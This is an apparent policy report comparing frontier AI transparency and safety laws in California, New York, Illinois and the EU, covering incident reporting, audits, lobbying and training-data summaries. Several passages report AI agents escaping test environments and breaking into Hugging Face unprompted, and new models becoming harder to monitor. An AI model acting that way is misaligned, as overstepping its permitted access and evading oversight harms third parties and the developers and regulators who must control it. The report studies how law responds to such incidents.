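The wider definition of an incident would probably have made the most difference in July, because a 48-hour deadline doesn't apply to incidents that developers don't have to report. Even then, the 48 hours would have started only when the developer discovered what had happened. Auditors with access during testing might have noticed the weak sandbox beforehand. The shutdown power would have been less useful, since officials can't stop an attack they don't know about.

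None of the recommendations is binding without new legislation. Legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on December 7. Newsom will soon leave office, so Governor-elect Xavier Becerra will probably decide whether to sign them.

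## New York and Illinois

The next two states to pass frontier AI laws started from the text of California's SB 53. New York Governor Kathy Hochul used it in December 2025 to replace most of a stricter bill. Illinois legislators copied much of it in May 2026 and added yearly independent audits, which California had dropped.

### The bill New York passed in June 2025

Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, introduced the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2025. In a memo, Bores wrote that developers should have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents.

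Legislators removed the outside audits and the employee protections before they voted, according to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025), which reported that the audits had raised concerns about cost and effectiveness. Bores's office thought existing labor law already protected most whistleblowers. Legislators amended the bill on June 3 and June 10, and both chambers passed it on June 12, according to BillTrack50's *NY S06953* (2025). The final text, in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), contains no audit requirement, but it does say that a safety plan must enable the developer "or third party" to comply with the law, which looks like a leftover.

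Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) attributes the loss of the audits to the March 2026 amendments, and Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) says New York requires a one-time audit. The bill texts support neither account. Hochul weakened the RAISE Act in many ways, but legislators had given up the audits six months before she rewrote it.

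Even without audits, the bill went well beyond SB 53. Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to write a safety plan, publish a redacted copy and, on request, let the attorney general see everything that federal law didn't protect. It had to record its tests in enough detail for an outsider to repeat them. It could not deploy the model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from certain weapons or from crimes a model committed on its own.

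The bill defined deployment to include a developer's own use of a model, except for training and testing. A company therefore could not have avoided the ban by using a dangerous model only internally.

The RAISE Act also selected developers by spending rather than revenue, applying to those that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. A startup that has spent $150 million on training and has $20 million in annual revenue would have had the full set of duties under New York's bill, but SB 53 gives it only the lighter duties of a small developer. A weakness of the spending test was that it counted only the final training run, priced at market rates for cloud computing, so as computing became cheaper, more models above 10^26 operations would have fallen below the spending threshold.

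Another clause covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained on the output of a larger one. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if its computing cost exceeded $5 million. This would have closed part of the gap SB 53 leaves for distilled models.

### Hochul's rewrite

New York's legislature customarily holds a bill until the governor asks for it, so Hochul could put off deciding on the RAISE Act until December. She could also ask for chapter amendments, a procedure in which the governor signs the bill as passed and legislators later pass a second law with changes they have agreed to in advance. MultiState estimated that Hochul had done this with about one in seven of the bills sent to her, more than any of her predecessors.

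On December 9, Hochul returned the RAISE Act with its text crossed out and replaced with a near copy of California's SB 53, according to people who had seen the document and spoke to Axios (*N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, 2025). AI companies and startups had been urging her to move the bill closer to California's law. She reportedly threatened to veto the bill without the changes (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026).

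That same week, Leading the Future, the political committee backed by Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, began running ads against Bores, who was running for Congress. The ads claimed that the RAISE Act would "crush jobs" and fail to keep people safe. They did not stop the bill, which Hochul signed ten days after rewriting it. The ads may have been aimed equally at legislators in other states who were considering similar bills. If so, they did not work in Illinois, where the House passed a bill with audit requirements six months later and no one voted against it.

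Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19 after legislators agreed to most of her changes. In her memo, she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The objection has some basis, since the bill didn't specify what made a risk "unreasonable". But it doesn't explain the lower fines or the revenue test, which are no more specific than the provisions they replaced.

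The legislature finished passing the agreed amendments on March 11, 2026, and Hochul signed them on March 27, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Where press accounts don't give the wording of Hochul's proposal, the middle column of the table uses SB 53's terms, on the assumption that the two matched.

| | Passed in June 2025 | Hochul's proposal | As amended in March 2026 |
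|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that spent over $100 million training frontier models | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Distilled models below 10^26 operations | Yes, above $5 million in computing cost | No | No |
| Ban on deploying dangerous models | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
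| Largest fine | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Court orders to change conduct | Yes | No | No |
| Independent audits | No | No | No |

### What New York lost

The new definition of an incident may matter as much as the fines and the ban, which got most of the press coverage. The June bill required a developer to report the theft or escape of a model's weights, a critical failure of its controls, or a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. The event had to be evidence of a greater risk of critical harm, but nobody had to be hurt. The amended law uses California's much narrower definition.

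If its models met the June bill's thresholds, OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in at Hugging Face, because nobody had asked the models to attack another company. Under the amended law, New York would face the same problem as California, and the shorter deadline would not help.

Other losses received less attention. The amended law doesn't require test records that outsiders could use to repeat an experiment. The attorney general no longer has a right to see the unredacted safety plan and can seek only fines under the law, whereas the June bill also allowed court orders.

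Hochul's text also added some useful duties. The amended law requires a transparency report at release and regular reports to the state on the risks of internal use, neither of which was in the June bill. It also lowers the threshold for a catastrophic risk from at least 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

### What legislators won back

Gounardes and Bores won back the 72-hour deadline, which starts once a developer has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred. They also changed a few words in the safety framework requirement. California's law requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" a list of subjects, while New York's requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them (Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025)). The new wording could make a real difference because the attorney general can seek a fine from a developer whose framework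 doesn't comply with the law. If a developer promises only "appropriate testing", its framework is much easier to challenge in New York than in California.

The most valuable gain was probably a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the office write regulations and consider new reporting or publication requirements. The law's examples of these include providing follow-up information after an incident and sending frameworks to the office, so the office could restore some of what the June bill had required. It can't waive the statute's own requirements, except by accepting incident reports made under federal rules that are at least roughly as strict.

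Large developers must pay for the office in proportionate shares, so it won't have to compete with hospitals and schools for its budget.

A large developer must also file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, and renew it every two years. A private company must name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it, and anyone who did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company has to name only owners of 50 percent or more. A late or false statement can cost the developer $1,000 a day. The statement identifies who controls a developer but does not cover how it trains or tests its models.

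Gounardes said New York had passed the strongest law in the country, and Bores said it had moved beyond SB 53. They were right about reporting deadlines, repeat fines and regulatory powers, but New York was weaker on whistleblowers because the amended law has no protections of its own for them. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result, telling The New York Times that similar laws in two large states were good for AI policy as a whole, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

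The amendments also gave developers more time by moving the RAISE Act's effective date to January 1, 2027. As passed, the act would have taken effect in March 2026, 90 days after Hochul signed it.

### The audit in Illinois

Illinois legislators adopted New York's 72-hour deadline, ownership statements, fees and fines along with most of California's text. State Senator Mary Edly-Allen and Representative Daniel Didech, both Democrats, sponsored SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Didech had proposed audits in an earlier bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, which also covered child safety.

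On May 27, 2026, the Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 and the House passed it by 110 to 0, according to *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework* (2026), a blog post by the software company Airia. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but it doesn't require large developers to publish frameworks or hire auditors until 2028.

From then on, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year. As enacted, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* limits the audit to the section on frameworks, transparency reports and reports on internal use. The auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with that section, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls.

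Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every model for biological risks before staff use it widely. The auditor compares test dates with usage records and finds that hundreds of employees used one model for two weeks before anyone tested it. The audit report should describe the lapse, give the reasons for it and recommend a fix. The attorney general could then seek a fine of up to $1 million, because the law also requires developers to follow their own frameworks.

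The audit would find much less if the framework made only vague promises, such as that the company "may" consult outside experts. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that several developers' frameworks make such promises. Illinois kept California's weaker wording about how a developer "approaches" each subject. New York's demand for detail may help, because a developer will probably publish one framework for all three states. Illinois auditors would then check the detailed promises that New York required.

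Even a perfect audit result wouldn't show that a model is safe. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that a company could do everything in its framework and still release something risky. The audit does cover slightly more than compliance with the framework, because the same section forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor who finds that the company's test results contradict its public claims should report it.

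The audit doesn't directly cover incident reports, which are in a separate section of the law. This omission is strange given Honda's record of leaving deaths and injuries out of its reports, and stranger because the law lets developers follow a federal standard instead only if that standard requires audits of incident reporting as well. An auditor may still find missing incidents, since the framework must explain how the developer identifies and responds to incidents.

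### What auditors see and what the public gets

The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the job, including the unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require the auditor to work on its premises, forbid copying or note-taking, and impose confidentiality. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so the "soft pressure" that a METR researcher described to California senators would remain.

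Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a short summary and a redacted copy. The developer makes the redactions itself, to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, and must describe what kind of material it removed and why. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also receive the redacted copy. If a developer removed the evidence for a finding, the audit section would give the state no clear right to see that evidence.

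Legislators weakened this part of the bill shortly before the vote. The table compares the Illinois General Assembly's May 11 *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) with the May 19 *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) that replaced it. The enacted law keeps all the May 19 provisions shown.

| | May 11 | May 19 |
|---|---|---|
| First audits | 2027 | 2028 |
| What the auditor reports | Any instances of noncompliance | Substantial compliance and material deviations |
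| State access to the report | Everything except what federal law protects | The developer's usual redactions apply |
| Limits on the auditor's notes and copies | None mentioned | The developer may impose them |
| Auditor's independence and expertise | Not mentioned | Required |
| What a federal standard can replace | Incident reporting | The whole law, if the standard also requires audits |

Some of these changes improved the audit. The May 11 text would have let a company hire an auditor it partly owned. The security limits are also reasonable for work with unreleased models, though a ban on taking notes could make a complicated audit very difficult. The loss of state access is harder to justify. Illinois exempts unredacted audit reports from its public records law, so giving them to the attorney general would not have made them public.

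The published reports may be most useful outside Illinois. California and New York also make it illegal for a large developer to break its own framework, but neither requires an independent audit. If an Illinois audit reports that a developer broke its framework, the attorneys general of those two states can learn of it from the report and sue under their own laws.

### Why the audits passed in Illinois

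The trade groups raised much the same objections that California legislators had heard. NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and Chamber of Progress called the audits premature because there were no certified auditors, agreed methods or safety standards. TechNet's Ninia Linero told a committee on May 20 that without national standards, private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations."

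They had a point about standards. The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from financial accounting whose meaning accountants have spent decades agreeing on. Two AI auditors could use quite different methods and reach different conclusions about the same company. But this is a bigger problem when auditors judge whether a safeguard is good enough than when they check whether a company did what it promised, which is most of what Illinois requires. California's new laws on auditors may also produce some standards before 2028.

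The audit in the Illinois bill was modest and started late, which probably made the bill easier to accept and is a popular explanation for its success. But this can't explain why Illinois differed from California. The audit clause that California legislators removed from SB 53 would also have checked developers against their own frameworks, and it would have started even later, in 2030.

New incidents are another possible reason. At the signing, Didech mentioned a mass shooting inspired by AI, an attack on a water utility that used AI systems, and Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic had announced Mythos in April, so legislators may well have had it in mind in May. The Hugging Face break-in began three days after Pritzker signed the bill, so it could not have influenced the bill's passage. The sponsors' speeches show how they argued for the law, but not why other legislators voted for it.

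The record better supports the explanation that the industry was split. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that would have to pay for the audits, supported SB 315, which made it hard for the trade groups to argue that the bill was unworkable for developers. By contrast, Anthropic had backed California's SB 53 after legislators removed the audits, and OpenAI had lobbied against that bill. In New York, both companies praised a law that no longer contained an audit requirement.

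This doesn't prove that their support was decisive, or explain why they gave it. OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told an Illinois Senate committee in April that matching laws in the three states could set a national direction. A company that wants one set of rules may accept an audit to get it, especially if it can follow a federal standard later. The May 19 changes also gave developers much of the confidentiality they might want, though no document shows who asked for the changes.

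Illinois also negotiated its bill after California and New York. Large developers already had to publish frameworks and follow them in California, and would soon have to in New York, so copying those duties added little to their obligations. Illinois legislators could spend most of their effort on the audit, while Californians had been negotiating over fines, thresholds, incidents and audits at once. Pritzker also helped by committing to sign the bill soon after it passed, whereas Hochul and Newsom's staff had sought changes to their states' bills.

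Opponents have nearly eighteen months from the signing to get the audit requirement delayed again or repealed before it takes effect.

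## The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Union requires developers to tell its regulator far more about frontier models than the American states do, but it requires much less public disclosure. Its AI Act became law in 2024 and applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, including companies with no office there. The Act calls these companies providers. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that details how they can comply.

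### Who learns what

The heaviest duties apply to models "with systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. This is a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. California does not require a transparency report on a model trained with 7 × 10^25 operations, but the EU requires its developer to evaluate it, secure it and report serious incidents.

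| Information | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a model has reached 10^25 operations, or will | Commission | Within two weeks |
| Technical documentation, including training compute and evaluation results | AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator | On request |
| The model's capabilities, limits and technical requirements | Companies that build products on it | When they integrate the model |
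| Serious incidents and what the provider did about them | AI Office | Without undue delay |
| Summary of training data | Public | At release |

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers plan large training runs well ahead, so the Commission should often hear of a model before its training ends. The US Commerce Department's abandoned 2024 rule would have required similar notices, but every quarter and for all planned runs. A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it.

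The technical documentation covers much of what outsiders usually have to guess, including the number of parameters, where the training data came from, and how many operations and how much time the training took. For models with systemic risk, it also covers how the provider tested the model and the results. Providers must keep the documentation up to date, but they only have to hand it over "upon request" (European Commission, *General FAQ*), so the AI Office has to know when to ask.

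A company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model receives a shorter file. The file must explain what the model can and can't do, but it doesn't have to include training compute or evaluation results. The public is entitled only to the training-data summary and a list of the models that the Commission classes as having systemic risk.

These duties began in August 2025, but models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*.

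### The December 2023 deal

The Commission's 2021 proposal had hardly considered general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament voted in June 2023 for binding duties on the developers of what it called foundation models. That November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper proposing "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead. Developers would write model cards explaining how their models worked and what their limits were, and there would be no sanctions at first. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, two young companies that hoped to catch up with American rivals, had lobbied against strict rules.

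Negotiators for the Parliament, the Commission and the member states reached a deal in December, in a session of about 36 hours. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, a 2025 report with the German group LobbyControl, concludes that the deal severely weakened most of the binding obligations. Both groups campaign against corporate lobbying. Their description is fair if the deal is compared with what the Parliament wanted, but the three governments lost their main point, because the final duties are law and the Commission can fine companies that break them.

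The Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it specifies little about which tests they must run, who must run them or who may read the results. Negotiators left those questions to a Code of Practice, which gave companies a second chance to bargain over them.

### Three drafts and a final text

The Commission appointed thirteen independent experts to write the Code, and about 1,000 people and organizations took part from September 2024. The experts published drafts in November, December and March. The final text came out on July 10, 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline.

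| | First draft, November 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance indicators | Planned | None | None |
| Outside evaluation before release | Where appropriate | Required, unless the model is safe enough | Required, unless the model is about as safe as an earlier one or no qualified evaluator is available |
| Publication of safety frameworks and model reports | Yes, with redactions | Information on systemic risks, where publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce them | Summaries, under the same condition |

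An indicator would have let an outsider check whether a company had carried out a measure. For a measure on securing model weights, the indicator might have been the number of employees who could copy them. The European Commission (2024) said the indicators in the Code should be proportionate to the risks and to the size of the provider. The second draft began to specify them, but they were gone by the third. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) describes that draft as more streamlined, with 16 commitments on safety and security and more detailed measures under each. The final Code has 10 such commitments.

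There is a reasonable case for dropping the indicators, because methods for testing models change quickly and a company can meet a numerical target without being any safer. But without the indicators, the AI Office has to argue with each company about whether its measures are "adequate", and the company will usually know more about the subject than the Office does.

Outside evaluation fared better in the bargaining. Companies objected to audits in California and Illinois because, they said, too few competent firms exist. The Code addresses this objection by keeping the duty but making an exception when no qualified evaluator is available. A provider could abuse the exception by searching halfheartedly, so under the Code providers should search early, and a public call lasting 20 working days is the suggested method. The Code's evaluators test the model itself, whereas the Illinois auditors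 will mostly check whether a company kept its promises.

The public's biggest loss in the bargaining was over what companies must publish. Under the final Code, each company gives the AI Office its safety framework and a report on each new model, with the results of the risk assessment and the reasons for releasing the model. It has to publish only summaries of these documents, and only if they are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The company decides whether they are, at least at first. California requires large developers to publish the framework itself. OpenAI had asked the state to accept the Code instead.

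The Code's rules on reporting incidents are stricter than any state law's. A signatory has five days to report a serious security breach, including the theft of a model's weights, and two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. In California, a developer doesn't have to report stolen weights unless someone is hurt as a result.

### Who had the drafters' attention

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl interviewed participants and obtained confidential lobbying papers. They found that model developers had their own workshops with the experts who led the drafting. Fifteen American companies were invited, nearly half the total. About 350 other organizations, including civil society groups, publishers and smaller businesses, could not attend and, according to sources, never received the promised minutes.

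These organizations took part in large online meetings, where they submitted questions in advance and voted on them. The AI Office normally took the top ten. Participants could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or write comments. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when, according to Dinah van der Geest of the free-expression group Article 19, officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

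The best evidence that companies influenced the Code concerns illegal discrimination. In their papers, Google and Microsoft used identical words to ask for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to be moved from the risks that every signatory must assess to an optional list. The third draft moved it, and the final Code left it off the mandatory list. Copyright shows a similar pattern. The second draft would have required companies to carry out due diligence on datasets they got from others, but the third replaced this with "reasonable efforts" to obtain adequate information about the datasets.

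The identical wording shows that the two companies coordinated, but not that they changed the drafters' minds. Member states and the US government were also pressing for a lighter Code, and an expert could honestly think that a code about catastrophes should leave discrimination to other laws. The report also found that the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process had ties to Microsoft, Google and other developers. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the two groups that such ties aren't automatically a conflict of interest, though they could compromise the consultants.

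Companies saw the process differently. Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed model developers, who were indeed outnumbered. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". Kroet reports in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said nobody had received "structural favouring" and everyone had the same channels. The claim about equal channels is hard to accept, because the Commission's announcement of the third draft offered dedicated workshops to model providers. A better defense would have been that only these companies know how their tests work, and that they had to be willing to sign the code.

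In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (June 2025), Paul Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Amin Oueslati of The Future Society, a nonprofit, wrote that officials had come to measure the Code's success by how many large companies signed it, so companies could weaken the text by threatening not to sign. Nemitz and Oueslati also allege that the Commission showed a few US companies the latest version before anyone else, though they don't say how they know.

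### Who signed

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and that Meta refused to sign. Meta had announced its refusal in February 2025, when the experts still had two versions to write, so its decision can't have been based on the final wording.

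Refusing to sign the Code doesn't exempt Meta from the Act. Meta still has to show that its own methods meet the Act's duties, which takes more work, but it avoids commitments that appear only in the Code. Outside evaluation may be one of these. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has called it an obligation of the AI Act, but the Act's preamble allows "internal or independent external testing", so a company that hasn't signed could argue that testing by its own staff is enough.

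### The first requests for information

During the first year the AI Office could only encourage companies to comply. On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to demand documents, test models itself, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher. A company with sales of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation under SB 53.

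The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Mondaq's date of August 29 is too late, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) quoted a spokesman on August 26 saying the requests had already gone out. Virkkunen posted about them on LinkedIn that weekend, which may explain the later date.

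More than 30 companies received requests, most of them about copyright and training data. The developers of some of the most advanced models got questions about safety and security. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) lists the topics: how the companies prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. The questions about outside evaluators are close to the details that California's legislators cut from SB 53.

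The Commission had known about the summer's break-ins for weeks by then. OpenAI and Anthropic had both told it before they told the public, officials said in Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The companies also volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026) summarizes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

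In November Virkkunen said that the AI Office had just sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. The office had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, and it had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). Virkkunen also said that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. The office asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

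Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on December 4 that the Commission may open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. Officially, the Commission was still assessing their replies.

### Whether the Act covers testing

Any such case will probably depend on the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, because the break-ins happened during tests. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, say the exemption leaves Europeans "unprotected" (The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*).

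The Commission disagrees. One of its officials said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they take effect if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* predicts that this broad reading will lead to the first court battles.

The exemption's wording contains no such rule about escapes. It does exclude testing "in real world conditions", but that phrase seems to mean deliberate trials outside the laboratory, which doesn't describe an accidental escape well. The duty to give notice offers the Commission a better argument. A provider must report a model once it knows that the model will pass 10^25 operations, which can be long before release, so the Act clearly imposes some duties before a model goes on sale. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested treating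 the incidents instead as a failure to assess the risks of internal research. That argument would be easier to sustain if the company already had the same model, or a closely related one, on the market.

If the companies win, the AI Office will lose much of its claim to information about the period when the known escapes happened. California's SB 53, by contrast, has no general exemption for testing, but its definition of an incident is too narrow.

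### Telling the regulator instead of the public

The case for the European approach is that companies will tell an official things they could not safely publish, such as how a model got out of its test environment. The Commission can also check what companies tell it, which California's Office of Emergency Services has no power to do. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a regulation in force since August 10 sets out how providers must give the Commission access to a model and how the Commission can appoint independent experts. Employees and companies that build on a model can report violations through a confidential channel.

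The AI Office may not have enough staff to use these powers. In July it had 145, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. That is far more than the eight California's Justice Department had expected to need, but the Office is also responsible for much of the rest of the Act. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff in the 2027 budget. In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, several nonprofits point out that the most demanding duties still depend on what providers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to learn to verify claims about compute and evaluation results.

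Virkkunen's remark about the press is the strongest evidence against relying on the regulator alone. The Commission had legal powers, incident reports and direct contact with the companies, and journalists still told it things it didn't know. US car regulators had the same trouble with Honda. With public disclosure, more people might spot an omission.

Outsiders also have no way to judge whether the Commission is doing its job. Regnier said that the Act had already forced companies to give regulators information, but would not say what. The Commission is under pressure from President Trump, who accuses it of using its technology laws against American companies. If it dropped a case, outsiders would have trouble telling whether the case was weak or the Commission wanted to avoid a trade dispute.

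The European duties are much harder to abolish than the US reporting scheme that Trump ended with a signature, because the Parliament and the member states would have to amend the Act. They did amend it in 2026, delaying the rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but they let enforcement against general-purpose models begin on time (Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026)).

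The Commission could disclose more without helping thieves or competitors. Every year it could publish the number of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, the number of incidents of each type, and the share of new models that outside evaluators had tested before release.

For now, Europeans can read the safety frameworks that the largest developers publish to comply with California's law. If Congress displaced the state laws, Europeans could be left with the Code's summaries and whatever companies chose to publish.

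## Public summaries of training data

The EU AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train each general-purpose model. California's AB 2013 requires something similar of anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians. Training data is the only part of training that both jurisdictions have tried to make public, but so far the largest developers have published few specifics under either law.

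### Who wants the information

The main organized users of the summaries are copyright holders, several of whom, including The New York Times, have already sued developers. According to the AI Act's preamble, the summaries should help copyright holders, among others, enforce their rights.

Copyright holders are rich and persistent enough to defend a disclosure duty, unlike the intended users of the oil payments rule. But they want different information than people worried about catastrophic risk do. A regulator can't learn from a list of the novels in a training set whether the model can help someone make a pathogen.

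The two interests overlap a little. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, points out that knowing the sources of training data can help outsiders judge whether someone might have planted text to make a model behave unsafely, and whether the model has already seen the questions in a test, which would inflate its score. AI researchers raised the second problem in a July court filing, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). Outsiders need to know the specific sources to judge either one. Someone who has written a test for biological risks can't learn from a phrase like "publicly available data" whether the page with the answers was in the training data.

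### What the two laws require

Governor Newsom signed AB 2013 in September 2024, the day before he vetoed SB 1047. Since January 1, 2026, developers have had to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets covering twelve topics:

- the sources or owners of the datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them
- how the data serves the system's purpose, what types of data points there are and roughly how many
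- whether the data includes intellectual property, personal information or aggregate consumer information
- how and why the developer cleaned or processed it
- when the developer collected the data and first used it
- whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning data that an AI model generated.

AB 2013 has no compute or revenue threshold and covers systems released since the start of 2022. It has no penalties of its own. In *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) expects the attorney general to enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law. Attorney General Rob Bonta has since used that law against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in.

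SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets, but AB 2013 has no such exception. A developer's main protection under AB 2013 is the phrase "high-level", which the statute doesn't define.

The European duty began on August 2, 2025, nine days after the Commission published the template that developers must use. The Commission had received more than 430 responses to a consultation in 2024. Open Future (2024), a European think tank, had argued that trade secrets should not be a blanket reason for withholding information about training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) takes a middle position, requiring specific details only where people need them to exercise their rights and varying the amount of detail by data source.

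Developers must name large public datasets, since anyone can already look at those. They only have to say whether they have licensed data from rights holders, and for what types of content. They must name other private datasets only if the public already knows about them. They must also name any models on the market that they used to produce synthetic data. They give the total amount of text by ticking one of three boxes, the highest of which is "more than 10 trillion tokens". They don't have to reveal the proportions in which they mixed their sources.

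The Commission asks so little about licensed data because the rights holders are parties to the licenses and know what they sold. That is fair to the rights holders, but researchers and the developer's business customers still can't tell what the licensed data contains.

The most revealing requirement is that developers list the top 10 percent of the domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. Small companies would list 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The 10 percent list would probably include a big newspaper but not an illustrator's small personal website. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, noted that the template left it unclear whether to rank text, images and other content separately or together, and warned that such vagueness could encourage companies to disclose less.

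The Commission declined to require information about individual works because the Act calls only for a "summary". It recommends, but does not require, that developers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped domains that aren't on the list.

### A year of missing summaries

The summary is due when a model goes on the European market. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty began, and Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025. Both companies published only very brief descriptions of the training data, much as they had for earlier models, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*.

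In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for summaries for their paper *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026). They used search engines and AI search tools, then looked through developers' compliance pages, model repositories and technical reports. They started with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found no summaries. Elsewhere they found four, plus a Microsoft file that resembled the template but had a different title.

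The researchers split the template into 242 questions, such as whether the developer had given a contact address. They scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 and gave more weight to the more important questions. The "transparency" score measures whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and the "usefulness" score measures whether people can find and understand it.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
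|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash, Poland | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

The scores are a good guide to how well developers filled in the form, but not to how much the public learned. Bria did well partly because it trained only on licensed data, for which the template requires little detail. Microsoft's summary scored 87 percent for the transparency of the document itself and zero for scraped data. One researcher scored each summary and another checked the scores. They recorded no disagreements, but this is weaker evidence that the scores are reliable than agreement between two people scoring separately.

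But the study showed that small organizations could complete the form. OpenAI and Google told Euractiv in January that they were still working out what the rules required. That was a weak excuse five months after the duty began, though the uncertainty about the domain list was real.

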